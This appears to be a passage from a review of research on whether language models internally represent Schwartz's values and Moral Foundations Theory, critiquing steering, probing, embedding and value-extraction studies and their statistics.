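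Shorter texts could help answer this. Yeste and Rosso worked with a related collection in which people had labelled individual sentences. Only about 11% of the sentences that expressed any value had more than one label. But finding enough examples of each value is difficult, since humility appeared in just 0.24% of all sentences.

They also compared Schwartz's order with a random circular order, a control that would be useful for value vectors too. During training, they penalised a classifier more for confusing values that are far apart on the circle. The random order helped the classifier as much as the real one. When they used the circle to correct the finished classifier's labels, only the real order made those labels fit the theory better. This result follows partly from the method, because they measured the fit with the same circle they had used for the corrections.

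### Finding the circle in ordinary text embeddings

A model could also arrange value vectors in a circle because it has learned how people talk about values. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a word or text, so texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If embeddings of value descriptions form the same circle, knowledge of language is enough to produce it.

In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) tested this with the 57 portraits of the PVQ-RR. They embedded each portrait, subtracted the average of all 57 embeddings, and then averaged the results for the three portraits that measure each value. No person or model answered the questionnaire to produce these embeddings. For each of the 171 pairs of values, the researchers compared the similarity of the embeddings with the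 correlation in answers from people in 49 cultural groups.

With the best embedding model, the two sets of figures correlated at 0.74, so the embeddings accounted for 55% of the variation in the human correlations. A two-dimensional map of the embeddings showed a recognisable circle. After the researchers rotated this map to match the human one, the coefficient of agreement was 0.88 for the first dimension and 0.82 for the second, where 1 is a perfect match.

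As with the value vectors, they had to subtract the average to see the oppositions as negative similarities. The original embeddings were all fairly similar because the portraits all describe people in the same kind of sentence.

The circle was much less clear with some other embedding models:

| Embedding model | Match with the human map, first dimension | Second dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Linq-Embed-Mistral | 0.88 | 0.82 |
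| Gemini | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| KaLM | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Jina | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| A model trained on personality items | 0.53 | 0.26 |

The best embedding model has 7 billion parameters, so it is itself a large language model. Its input also included the questionnaire's instruction to think about how much each person "is or is not like you", so it may have produced something like a respondent's preferences. However, Gemini, which came second, was given the portraits without any instruction.

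Memorisation is harder to rule out, because the questionnaire is public and any of these models may have been trained on it, along with articles that explain the theory. Pellert and colleagues consider this a minor concern, since they never told the models what they were trying to reconstruct. But a model trained on text about Schwartz's theory might still place conformity and self-direction far apart, even if no one mentioned the theory to it. That placement would also reflect knowledge of text rather than the model's own priorities.

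The correlation of 0.74 does not show that embeddings recover the circle better than activations do, because Pellert and colleagues compared embeddings with human data, while Abootorabi and colleagues compared vectors with an idealised circle. The texts also differed, since Schwartz wrote each portrait to express one value, whereas the arguments were about public issues. The embedding study does show that the meaning of short descriptions can produce most of the pattern.

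Research on other concepts suggests how this could happen. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) studied why language models arrange the months in a circle. How often two months appear together in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. January and February, for example, appear together about as often as November and December. Karkada and colleagues proved that statistics with this pattern produce a circle in word embeddings, and found that their predictions also fit large language models.

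The circle of months largely remained even when researchers removed every sentence that mentioned two months together. The months still occur with other words whose use varies over the year, such as words for weather and holidays, and these are enough to preserve the order. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the mathematics to other symmetries and finds corresponding patterns for the chords in Bach's chorales.

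A model could learn Schwartz's circle from human writing without having similar motivations, just as it can place January next to February without preferring one month to another. Values could form a circle if people mention tradition more often with conformity than with stimulation, and the conversation ratings in *Value Faces* suggest that they do. This pattern in text may well come from human motivation, since what people care about affects what they say.

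This explanation also fits the other results. Larger models have learned more about language, and base models learn only from text, so both should show the circle well. The explanation could also account for the side effects of steering. If steering towards caring makes answers about looking after people more likely, it will also make answers about being dependable more likely, because the two kinds of answer have similar meanings.

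The explanation is not proven for the vectors that Abootorabi and colleagues studied. Researchers could test it by embedding the same positive and negative answers with an ordinary embedding model, computing 20 differences in means and comparing them with the circle in the same way. If the correlation were also about 0.5, the activations would have added nothing beyond the similarity of the texts. If it were much lower, they could check whether the value vectors still follow the circle after accounting for that similarity.

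To show that the circle organises a model's own priorities, researchers would have to compare models with different priorities, as they do with people. For instance, they could train many copies of a base model on varied material and record each copy's unprompted recommendations. Under Schwartz's theory, copies that favour tradition more than the others do should also favour stimulation less.

### A causal graph from questionnaire answers

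In *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that models organise values very differently from people. They changed a model's questionnaire answers in many ways and tried to infer which values influence which others, rather than comparing the angles between vectors.

The study used 17 ValueBench dimensions, each with more than 20 questions. Only one of these, achievement, is among Schwartz's ten basic values. The others include resilience, social cynicism, breadth of interest and anxiety disorder.

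The researchers tested Gemma-2B-IT and Llama3-8B-IT, two small chatbots. Each answered as 100 invented people with different jobs and personality types, and also with no assigned role. The researchers chose 25 sparse-autoencoder features that were highly active on the words "your values" in the prompt. In each of the 101 conditions, they amplified these features a hundredfold, one at a time. This gave 2,525 runs per model, each with a score for all 17 dimensions.

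They then used the Peter-Clark algorithm to draw a causal graph, in which an arrow from one value to another means that changing the first should change the second. The algorithm starts by linking every pair of values. It removes a link if the two values' scores are statistically unrelated once other values are taken into account. It then uses the pattern of remaining links to give links a direction.

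The researchers tested the graph with 25 new roles and a separate set of questions. Whenever a role or feature changed one value, they checked whether the values downstream of it in the graph changed too. They did the same with a reference graph from GPT-4o.

| Model and method of change | Downstream values that changed, model's graph | Same, reference graph | Other values that changed, model's graph | Same, reference graph |
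|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, roles | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Gemma, features | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Llama, roles | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Llama, features | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.55 |

The graphs inferred from each model's answers have some predictive power. For Llama with features, values downstream of a change moved in 74% of cases and other values in 46%. For Gemma with features, the difference was only 6 percentage points. The values the reference graph marked as downstream changed less often than the rest, so using it was worse than using no graph.

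Kang and colleagues infer that the models' value structures still differ from human theories such as Schwartz's, but they had no human answers for comparison. Instead, they gave GPT-4o the list of 17 dimensions and asked it to draw causal links between them based on "theoretical principles like Schwartz's Theory of Basic Human Values" and common sense. Schwartz's theory describes which values are compatible and which conflict, not which ones cause others, and it does not cover anxiety disorder or breadth of interest. GPT-4o therefore had to invent most of the graph, so the graph's errors are weak evidence about whether the models resemble people.

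The test also counts any change in a value's score as a success, whether the score rises or falls. It therefore can't show whether strengthening one value weakens its opposite, which is the most distinctive claim of Schwartz's theory. A graph could do well on the test by pointing its arrows at values whose scores change easily.

It is also doubtful that the arrows are causal. The algorithm normally assumes that no hidden factor affects several of the measured values at once. A role is such a factor, since telling a model to answer as a young female engineer can change its answers about risk, art and religion together. On average, a role changed 14.6 of the 17 values in Gemma and 7.7 in Llama, compared with about 4 for a sparse-autoencoder feature. Kang and colleagues use these figures to argue that features allow more precise steering, but the figures also show how many values a single role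 can affect directly.

The study does not contradict the partial circle that Abootorabi and colleagues found, because it used different values and had no human results for comparison. For a fair comparison, researchers would give the same 17 questionnaires to a large group of people, infer a graph from their answers by the same method, and test how well that graph predicts changes in the models.

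## Moral Foundations Theory tested inside models

Moral Foundations Theory is the other main psychological theory whose concepts researchers have looked for inside language models. It covers less than Schwartz's theory because it concerns only what people judge to be right or wrong, so it leaves out values such as stimulation and achievement. Researchers have used much the same tools for both theories, including differences in means, probes and steering.

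### Five foundations in two groups

Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists developed Moral Foundations Theory. They argue that moral judgment draws on several innate concerns, called foundations, and that each evolved in response to a different problem. Care, for instance, helped people protect their children, and sanctity helped them avoid disease.

| Foundation | People approve of | People condemn | Group |
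|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Kindness, protecting the vulnerable | Cruelty, violence | Individualizing |
| Fairness | Justice, respect for rights | Cheating, exploitation | Individualizing |
| Loyalty | Standing by one's group | Betrayal | Binding |
| Authority | Respect for legitimate leaders and traditions | Disobedience, disrespect | Binding |
| Sanctity | Purity of body and mind | Degradation, contamination | Binding |

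The individualizing foundations protect individuals, and the binding foundations tie people into groups. In surveys, people who give more weight to the binding foundations tend to be more politically conservative.

The list of foundations has changed over time. Some versions add liberty, meaning opposition to oppression, to the individualizing group. In 2023, Mohammad Atari and colleagues, including Haidt and Graham, split fairness into equality and proportionality, the idea that rewards should match what people contribute. They call sanctity "purity". They also found that the relations between foundations vary between societies, so the two groups may not be universal.

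Psychologists measure the foundations with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) uses a Norwegian version to compare prompt steering with activation steering. A newer questionnaire, the MFQ-2, follows the 2023 revision. Researchers also use short scenes of wrongdoing, called vignettes, and a dictionary of moral words. However, *MFTCXplain* (2025) notes that the link between people's moral words and their moral concerns is inconsistent across foundations.

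The main rival to Moral Foundations Theory is the theory of dyadic morality, by Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray. They argue that moral judgments depend largely on a single perception, that someone is harming someone else. A person who condemns a crude joke at a funeral, for example, may be thinking of the distress it would cause the family. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes the human evidence as graded. Surveys often find several dimensions, but the dimensions correlate. Brain imaging finds overlapping but distinguishable patterns of activity for different moral concerns.

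Moral Foundations Theory predicts much less about structure than Schwartz's theory does. As Abootorabi and colleagues point out, it has no circle and no opposing pairs. It does not imply that people who care about authority care less about suffering, and a person can rate all five foundations highly. It predicts only that foundations in the same group resemble each other more than foundations in different groups. Five foundations can be divided into a group of two and a group of three in only ten ways, so the predicted division would fit best by chance one time in ten.

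### From vignettes to Reddit posts

Yu and colleagues tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven open Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

The researchers started with a published set of one-sentence vignettes, such as one about a girl who laughs when another student forgets her lines in a play. They used GPT-5 mini to write more in the same style, so that each foundation had more than 200 vignettes. A sixth category, social norms, covers acts that break a convention without being immoral. A made-up example is wearing pyjamas to a restaurant.

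Each foundation's vector is a difference in means. The researchers averaged the activations at the last token of the foundation's vignettes, then subtracted the average for either social norms or other foundations. For example, the first contrast compares cruelty with mere oddness, and the second compares it with disobedience.

They then tested the vectors on Reddit posts that people had labelled with moral foundations, keeping only posts with a single, confident label. They had not used these posts to build the vectors. Each post gets a score that shows how far its activation extends along the vector. To compare the posts for one foundation with a non-moral baseline, the researchers used a standardised Wasserstein distance:

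separation = (average gap between the two sets of scores, matched from lowest to highest) / (typical spread within a set)

Suppose authority posts average 3.0, non-moral posts average 2.6, and both sets have the same shape and a standard deviation of 1. The separation is then 0.4. In a random pair with one post of each kind, the authority post will have the higher score about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

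In the base models, separation ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 across the 35 combinations of model and foundation. Authority had the highest median, at 0.39 (61% in terms of random pairs), and loyalty the lowest, at 0.24 (56%). Even Qwen2.5-7B, the model with the clearest separation, averaged only 66% of random pairs. The vectors capture something that carries over from short invented scenes to real posts, but they are poor detectors of moral content.

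These scores are also somewhat inflated because, for each model and foundation, the researchers reported the layer with the largest separation, considering only layers where the moral posts scored higher than the baseline. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the moral posts scored lower than the baseline in 33% of layers on average. Choosing the layer using half of the posts and measuring separation on the other half would remove the inflation from picking the best layer.

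### Changes after instruction tuning

The scores for base models suggest that the directions form before a model becomes an assistant. Instruction tuning then changed them differently in each family:

| Model | Change in separation after instruction tuning |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Care rose by 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No foundation changed by more than 0.14 |
| Mistral-7B | Sanctity rose by 0.25 |
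| Qwen2.5-7B | All five fell, by 0.09 to 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-30B | Smaller changes, mostly declines |

The declines may be smaller than they look, because the researchers compared both versions at the layer where the base model scored highest, and the tuned model may score higher at another layer. The increases are more convincing because they appeared despite this bias. When the researchers used each version's own best layer, the tuned Qwen2.5 models typically had lower or similar peaks, so tuning probably does weaken the directions in some of them.

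Tuning also made the directions more consistent in the Llama models. The share of layers where moral posts scored below the baseline fell from 33% to 4% in the smaller model and from 25% to 3% in the larger one. Abootorabi and colleagues found that instruction tuning weakened the fit to Schwartz's circle, but they found this in a Qwen model, so Llama models might differ.

### Sparse features and their topics

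Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to break the vectors into smaller parts in four of the models. In every fourth layer, they picked the ten features closest in direction to each foundation's vector. GPT-5.1 then described each feature from the web passages that activated it most. Five people who knew the theory checked the features GPT-5.1 had assigned to a foundation and corrected about 8% of cases.

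Some features fit their foundation well. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, one care feature responds to graphic accounts of suffering, and in Qwen2.5-7B another responds to definitions of compassion. Others seem to be about a topic:

| Foundation | What the feature responds to |
|---|---|
| Authority | Job titles with "assistant", such as assistant professor |
| Authority | Management systems and maintenance procedures |
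| Care | Descriptions of healthy, low-calorie food |
| Fairness | The quality of medical evidence |
| Sanctity | Health and immunity, with a sample passage about how the body processes drugs |

A passage about maintenance procedures involves organisations and rules, but nobody in it obeys or defies anyone. If features that respond to such passages lie close to the authority vector, the vector partly represents the settings where authority comes up.

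No feature received a confident loyalty label. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the limited sample of 50,000 web documents, which may have contained too few suitable passages.

### Steering answers to moral questionnaires

To test whether the vectors affect answers, the researchers added them to the residual stream while the model rated MFQ-2 statements from 1 to 5. As in G-EVAL, each rating is an average of the five options weighted by their probabilities, so a small shift in probability can change the rating even if the most likely answer stays the same.

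They used seven strengths, ranging from −0.20 to 0.20 times the average length of an activation in that layer. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the foundation's score rose almost linearly with the strength. The exceptions were care and authority in the instruction-tuned Qwen3-30B. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models they checked.

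The effects were often small. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B had a slope of 0.41, so the strongest push raised the score by about 0.41 × 0.20 = 0.08 points on the five-point scale. The instruction-tuned version had a slope of 1.42, which gave a gain of about 0.28 points. For Mistral-7B, the gains were 0.03 points in the base version and 0.52 in the instruction-tuned version. In the Qwen models, instruction tuning instead reduced the slopes to between a quarter and a half of their original size.

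The way the researchers chose the layer makes the figure of 68 out of 70 less impressive. They tried every layer and, among those where the response was close to a straight line, kept the one with the strongest rise. Small pushes in almost any direction tend to produce a nearly straight response, since a short stretch of a smooth curve looks straight. A random vector might raise the score in about half of the layers, so a search through dozens of layers would probably find one with a rising, nearly straight response. Running the same search with random vectors would show how much larger the real effects are.

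The researchers also measured each vector's effect only on its own foundation, so a general tendency to agree could again explain some of the rise.

Steering with the sum of the ten sparse features had a larger effect than steering with the whole vector in 17 of 20 combinations. The difference was clearest for authority and loyalty in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, where the whole vectors did little. Yu and colleagues suggest that tuning had hidden these concerns within the direction for social norms and that the features recovered them. But the features also lowered this model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about 3.4 points, compared with 0.6 for the whole vector. Some of their larger effect may come from disrupting the model more broadly.

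### Transfer to Schwartz's values and politics

A stricter test is whether the vectors change answers to questionnaires from other theories. To check this, the researchers subtracted the average for authority from the average for care and added the resulting vector while the model answered the 21-item PVQ. They expected scores for universalism, benevolence and their higher-order group, self-transcendence, to rise, and scores for tradition, conformity and conservation to fall.

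Each of the six scores moved in the expected direction in 10 or 11 of the 14 models, or 64 of 84 cases (76%) in total. Chance would give about half. The cases are not independent, since the self-transcendence score is computed from universalism and benevolence, and many of the models are closely related. The researchers centred the PVQ scores, so a general tendency to agree cannot explain the result. The effects were again modest. The largest shift in the expected direction was for conformity in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, where the strongest push lowered the score by about a quarter of a point on a six-point scale.

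The political test failed. The models rated their own views from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), and steering towards care should have made them more liberal. Only four models became more liberal, while six became more conservative and four did not change noticeably. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the noise in a single question and to developers' training against stating political views. That training can explain why some instruction-tuned models did not move, but four of the seven base models also became more conservative. The main text therefore overstates these results when it says that steering recovers the known link between binding foundations and conservatism.

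### Probes for six foundations

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, August 2026) used a tighter control for topic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 40 moral sentences for each of six foundations, including liberty, and each was paired with a neutral sentence of similar length, structure and topic. The main model was OLMo-2 1B, a small base model from the research institute Ai2. The study also included a 7-billion-parameter version, as well as OLMoE, a related model that sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks.

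Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe for each foundation in each of the small model's 16 layers, using 32 of the pairs for training and 8 for testing. For every foundation, the probe in at least one layer reached 100% accuracy. The main question was how the probes' directions relate to one another. The cosines between the six directions would be close to 1 if the model recognised only "something moral", and close to 0 if the foundations had nothing in common.

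The average cosine was between 0.23 and 0.27 in the layers where the directions were reliable. A simple model helps to interpret this. Suppose each direction consists of one part that all six share and one part of its own, and that all these parts have length 1 and are at right angles to one another:

direction = √c × shared part + √(1 − c) × own part

The cosine between any two directions is then c. With c = 0.26, the shared part accounts for 26% of each direction's squared length and the foundation's own part for 74%. Errors in estimating the directions also count toward the foundation's own part, so the true shared part is probably larger.

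For comparison, Reblitz-Richardson built six non-moral probes in the same way, for properties such as sentiment, tense and topic. Their average cosine was 0.013, so training six probes does not by itself produce the shared part. The shared part still may not be specifically moral, because moral sentences also tend to be emotional. Reblitz-Richardson says the main missing control is a comparison with emotional but non-moral sentences.

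The geometry appeared early in training. The average cosine rose from 0.06 at the start to 0.34 at step 5,000, then fell slowly to 0.29 by step 36,000. This supports Yu and colleagues' conclusion that moral directions form while a model learns to predict text.

### The predicted groups do not appear

Both studies compared the foundations with one another and found little sign of the individualizing and binding groups. Yu and colleagues measured how well a vector that contrasts two foundations separates the Reddit posts labelled with them:

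- Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 models, with separations between 0.06 and 0.27.
- Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models, although the theory groups it with care.
- Sanctity was far from the other four foundations in 12 models, although the theory groups it with loyalty and authority.

In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, separation was 0.82 between sanctity and authority but 0.07 between loyalty and authority. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a separation of 0.07 means picking the right post from a random pair about 52% of the time. The model may still distinguish betrayal from disobedience, because a vector built from vignettes can fail on Reddit posts for other reasons.

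Reblitz-Richardson tested whether directions within each group of three were more similar than directions across groups. The predicted division never ranked higher than fourth of the ten possible divisions. With only ten divisions, even a first-place ranking would not have reached the usual threshold for significance, so a small effect remains possible.

Yu and colleagues found sanctity isolated, and Reblitz-Richardson's results may be consistent with that. Reblitz-Richardson's clustering most often put sanctity with care, in 10 of 16 layers, but it may have grouped them mainly because both are far from the rest. In all three layers for which Reblitz-Richardson published full results, care and sanctity are less similar than the average pair. Loyalty and authority are the most similar pair in two of those three layers, which agrees with Yu and colleagues.

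Abootorabi and colleagues obtained a more favourable result in a small check of their own. They used the 2023 list, with care and equality as individualizing and proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity as binding. From labelled Reddit posts, they built 200 questions with contrasting answers for each foundation and computed vectors with the same seven steering methods they had used for Schwartz's values. They then calculated

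group separation = (average cosine within groups) − (average cosine across groups)

The four methods that start from activations scored between 0.04 and 0.10 on two base models. The three output-trained methods scored between −0.03 and 0.03, and raw activations scored at most 0.002. The two kinds of method therefore differ outside Schwartz's theory too.

The scores are weak evidence for the groups themselves. Only seven pairs lie within a group, and six of those are binding pairs. If loyalty and authority had a cosine 0.6 higher than every other pair, that alone would produce a score of 0.6 / 7, or about 0.09. These two foundations were close in the other studies, so they may account for much of the result. Counting proportionality as binding may also raise the scores, since Yu and colleagues found fairness close to authority. Abootorabi and colleagues present the score without a significance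 test and say the check is not a full test of geometry.

### Do separate directions support moral pluralism?

Yu and colleagues conclude that their results support pluralism, the view that morality has several distinct foundations, over accounts that base morality on harm alone. They write that models separate moral content into "multiple, irreducible geometric dimensions".

Their main measurements cannot establish this, because they compare each foundation with a non-moral baseline. If a model had a single direction for harm, and posts about betrayal, cheating and disobedience all mentioned harm more often than non-moral posts do, that direction would separate the posts for every foundation from the baseline. The comparisons between foundations are more relevant, and their results are mixed. Care and sanctity are fairly distinct in most models, but loyalty and authority nearly coincide.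 Yu and colleagues describe fairness, loyalty and authority as one cluster, which leaves three distinguishable kinds of moral content instead of five. They add that this arrangement should not count for or against the theory as an account of human morality, and the same caution should apply to the separations they cite in its favour.

Separate directions are also easy to find when the texts have been sorted into categories beforehand. Reblitz-Richardson's probes for tense and grammatical number were as accurate as the moral ones, so a probe's accuracy does not show that a category is foundational. When Reblitz-Richardson had an algorithm group the moral sentences by their activations, without labels, the groups hardly matched the foundations, with agreement of at most 0.03 (0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match). The foundations can be distinguished in the activations, but the moral sentences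 differ mainly in other ways.

Topic and vocabulary are the most obvious alternative explanation. Stories about authority involve teachers, bosses and police officers, while stories about sanctity involve bodies and food. Yu and colleagues have several replies:

- The vignettes have similar lengths, averaging 12 to 15 words in every category.
- The moral vignettes are not uniformly more negative than the social norms. Loyalty is more positive on average and authority more negative, so the vectors cannot all be measuring negative tone.
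- The directions also work on Reddit posts, which have a different style and different authors.
- Two other measures of separation give almost the same ranking of models and foundations.

The Reddit test is the strongest of these, since it rules out quirks of GPT-5 mini's writing. Topic could still explain the result, because Reddit posts about authority are also likely to mention governments and police. Reblitz-Richardson's neutral partners control for topic better. If a moral sentence and its partner are both about a teacher, the teacher largely cancels out in the subtraction. Words like "defied" and "betrayed" remain, but they are part of what makes a sentence about authority or loyalty.

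Reblitz-Richardson also recomputed the directions for the 7-billion-parameter model from 30 of the original human-written vignettes, five per foundation. Each foundation's new direction had a cosine of only 0.07 to 0.21 with its old one, while directions for different foundations computed from the same set of texts had an average cosine of about 0.4 or more. The choice of texts therefore affected the directions more than the choice of foundation did. Part of the mismatch arises because five vignettes give a noisy estimate, and Reblitz-Richardson takes the positive cosines as a sign that the directions reflect the model and not just one dataset. However, the positive cosines could also come entirely from what the directions for all foundations have in common. One could test this by checking whether the old care direction is more similar to the new care direction than to the new loyalty direction.

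Dilemmas provide better evidence that the foundations are distinct. Claude wrote 300 dilemmas that each set two foundations against each other, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. Reblitz-Richardson trained a new probe for each of the 15 pairs of foundations and measured how much of its direction lay in the plane spanned by the two foundations' directions. Averaged over layers, the share was 9.1%, compared with 3.9% for pairs of unrelated foundations. If the model represented only general wrongness, the two figures should be about equal. The overlap is small, though, and some of it may come from words that occur in both the dilemmas and the earlier sentences.

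Even perfectly separate directions would not refute the harm-based account. Schein and Gray can accept that people distinguish betrayal from pollution, because they claim only that people condemn both for the same reason, which is that both seem harmful. Most of the evidence here concerns value understanding, in this case the ability to tell kinds of wrongdoing apart, while the dispute is about how people reach a moral judgment. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how their directions relate to the harm-based theory.

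To test that theory, researchers would need to find a direction for perceived harm in a model's activations. They could have people rate many acts for how harmful and how wrong they are, then compute the direction from acts that differ in harm but belong to the same foundation. They could then remove this direction and have the model rate the wrongness of various acts, including some that seem to harm nobody, such as cleaning a toilet with a national flag. If the ratings fell together across all foundations, the model's judgments would depend largely on harm. If the model still rated disloyal and impure acts as wrong but no longer rated cruel acts that way, the result would favour separate foundations, at least as a description of how the model judges.

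## Value lists drawn from what models write

Schwartz's theory and Moral Foundations Theory both trace values to human needs, such as cooperation and the avoidance of disease. A language model has no body to protect, so neither theory gives a reason to expect these values in it. A human list could still describe a model's answers well, because models learn from text by people who have these needs, and users ask them about jobs, families and health.

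According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), researchers studying models' values use Schwartz's theory most often. Since 2024, some researchers have instead built lists of values from what models write.

### Asking models to name their values

*Beyond Human Norms* (Biedma, Yi and colleagues, 2024) introduces ValueLex, a method based on the lexical hypothesis from personality psychology, the idea that a language comes to have words for what matters to its speakers. The researchers asked more than 30 models to name their own values, using 15 wordings of the question. They varied sampling settings such as temperature and counted each combination as a separate respondent, for a total of 525.

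The answers contained 43,884 words but only 197 different value words. The researchers used factor analysis to find words that tend to appear together, then grouped them by meaning and had GPT-4 name the groups.

| Dimension | Subdimension | Example words |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Self-competent | Accuracy, knowledge |
| Competence | User-oriented | Helpful, informative |
| Character | Social | Friendliness, empathetic |
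| Character | Idealistic | Altruism, freedom |
| Integrity | Professional | Confidentiality, explainability |
| Integrity | Ethical | Unbiased, justice |

By contrast, Biedma and colleagues found 564 different value words in only 11,652 words from base models, and these fell into a pattern like Schwartz's two oppositions. One LLaMA base model listed family, happiness, money, health and faith, while the instruction-tuned Tulu 2 listed confidentiality, competence, integrity, objectivity and respect. They conclude that base models absorb human values from text and that later training shifts models towards a value system of their own.

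The lists may differ only because the models describe themselves differently. A base model asked for its values continues the text as a person might, so its list should look human. An instruction-tuned model has learned to describe itself as an assistant, and Tulu 2's list would fit in a professional code of conduct. ValueLex therefore measures self-descriptions, which Contreras found to be a poor guide to other kinds of model behaviour.

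Biedma and colleagues also say that the three dimensions do not conflict with one another, unlike Schwartz's values. Having a model list words is a weak test of this, because it can list both accuracy and kindness without having to choose between them.

Later researchers disagree about ValueLex. *Value Compass Benchmarks* (2025) adopts ValueLex's three dimensions as the "unique value system" of language models. In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that asking models for value words invites biased answers, and that nobody had tested whether the dimensions were reliable or useful.

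### Five factors from free text

Ye and colleagues had language models extract values from existing model-written text. They then measured how strongly 33 instruction-tuned models expressed these values in free-form answers. Each model answered under 21 prompts that steered it towards different values, and each of the 693 model-prompt pairs counted as one respondent. Principal component analysis produced five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality.

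These factors do conflict, since social responsibility, rule-following and rationality tend to rise together and fall as risk-taking rises. The researchers also report that the factors form a circle. However, as in the Value Anchor experiment, the prompts created many of the differences between respondents. A model told to seek excitement will sound bolder and less careful, so the five factors may partly reflect human priorities that the researchers assigned.

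Ye and colleagues compared their factors with Schwartz's values on two measures of fit and one test of prediction. A CFI of 1 and an RMSEA of 0 would mean a perfect fit. For the last column, a simple classifier used each model's value scores to predict which of two models was safer.

| Value system | CFI | RMSEA | Correct safety predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five factors | 0.68 | 0.12 | 87% ± 9 |
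| Schwartz's four groups | 0.56 | 0.10 | 81% ± 15 |
| Schwartz's ten values | 0.23 | 0.11 | 74% ± 16 |

The researchers conclude that their system is superior. It has the best CFI but the worst RMSEA, and none of the three systems fits well, because all fall below the CFI of 0.90 that researchers usually want. The ranges for safety prediction also overlap. Schwartz's system was at a disadvantage too, because the researchers derived their own five factors from half of these data but used an embedding model to assign the extracted values to Schwartz's categories by similarity of meaning.

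### Values in real conversations

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, studied the values a model expresses when people use it for their own purposes. They began with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, about 91% of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They removed conversations whose answers rest mainly on facts, which left 308,210.

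To protect privacy, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read these conversations instead of a person. It named each value that the assistant expressed, using one to four words. The researchers define a value as any normative consideration that guides how a model chooses a response. For example, if a user complains that their role at work doesn't suit them, advice to reshape the role counts as "personal agency", and advice to use the role to build new skills counts as "professional growth".

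This produced 3,307 different values, with an average of four per conversation. The researchers grouped them by meaning into five categories:

| Category | Share of all value labels | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | 31.4% | Efficiency, quality, use of resources |
| Epistemic | 22.2% | Rigour, logical consistency, learning |
| Social | 21.4% | Relationships, community, respect |
| Protective | 13.9% | Safety, ethical treatment, preventing harm |
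| Personal | 11.1% | Authenticity, autonomy, personal growth |

The most common values were helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). Most of the others were very rare.

To find out which values go with which tasks, the researchers compared how often each pair occurred with how often it would occur if values and tasks were unrelated:

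residual = (observed − expected) / √[expected × (1 − value's share) × (1 − task's share)]

Suppose "healthy boundaries" makes up 1% of 100,000 labels and 2% of all the labels come from relationship advice. If the two were unrelated, the expected number of "healthy boundaries" labels from relationship advice would be 20. If the actual number is 60, the residual is (60 − 20) / √(20 × 0.99 × 0.98), or about 9.1, well above the study's threshold of 4.33. With ten times as much data and the same proportions, the residual would be about 28.7. A large residual is therefore evidence that an association is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't measure how strong the association is.

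"Healthy boundaries" stood out in relationship advice, "human agency" in discussions of technology ethics, and "historical accuracy" (residual 24.55) in questions about controversial events. Some of these associations reveal little about preferences. "Historical accuracy", for example, is very unlikely to come up unless the user asks about history.

Claude supported users' values in about 43% of conversations and resisted them in 5.4%. It stated its own values openly more often when it resisted, for example by appealing to harm prevention or intellectual honesty. Huang, Durmus and colleagues suggest that resistance shows the model's priorities most clearly. This fits Schwartz's view that a value's importance is relative to other values, because Claude puts something else ahead of helping when it refuses.

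### What the extracted labels measure

In a published example, a user asks for a shorter title for an artificial dessert sold online. The extractor lists helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence as the assistant's values. With a stricter prompt that counts only explicitly stated values, it finds none. The four labels describe a competent reply but do not show that the assistant put clarity ahead of another goal. Many of the most common labels may be of this kind.

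Under the extraction prompt, supporting a user's values also counts as a value of the assistant. If Claude writes a prayer on request, the extracted value may be "religious devotion". The researchers acknowledge that this mixes what Claude writes with what it favours.

Six people reviewed the values extracted from 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback, and accepted the values in 98.8% of cases. They judged whether a finished list was reasonable, which is much easier than writing a matching list independently. The study did not measure how well the reviewers agreed with each other. The researchers note that Claude, which is trained to be helpful, may be inclined to find helpfulness in its own conversations. Their method needs a lot of usage data, so developers cannot use it on a model before release.

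### Four axes in newer models

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* reduced the 3,307 values to 339 by merging those with similar meanings. Claude marked each value as present or absent in 309,815 conversations, drawn equally from three newer models and 20 languages. The researchers controlled for task, topic and the user's own values, then looked for groups of values that tend to appear together. They found four axes:

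- Deference or caution: accommodating the user, or guarding against risk.
- Warmth or rigour: encouragement, or accuracy.
- Depth or brevity: explaining at length, or doing only what the user asked.
- Candour or execution: admitting uncertainty, or delivering a polished result.

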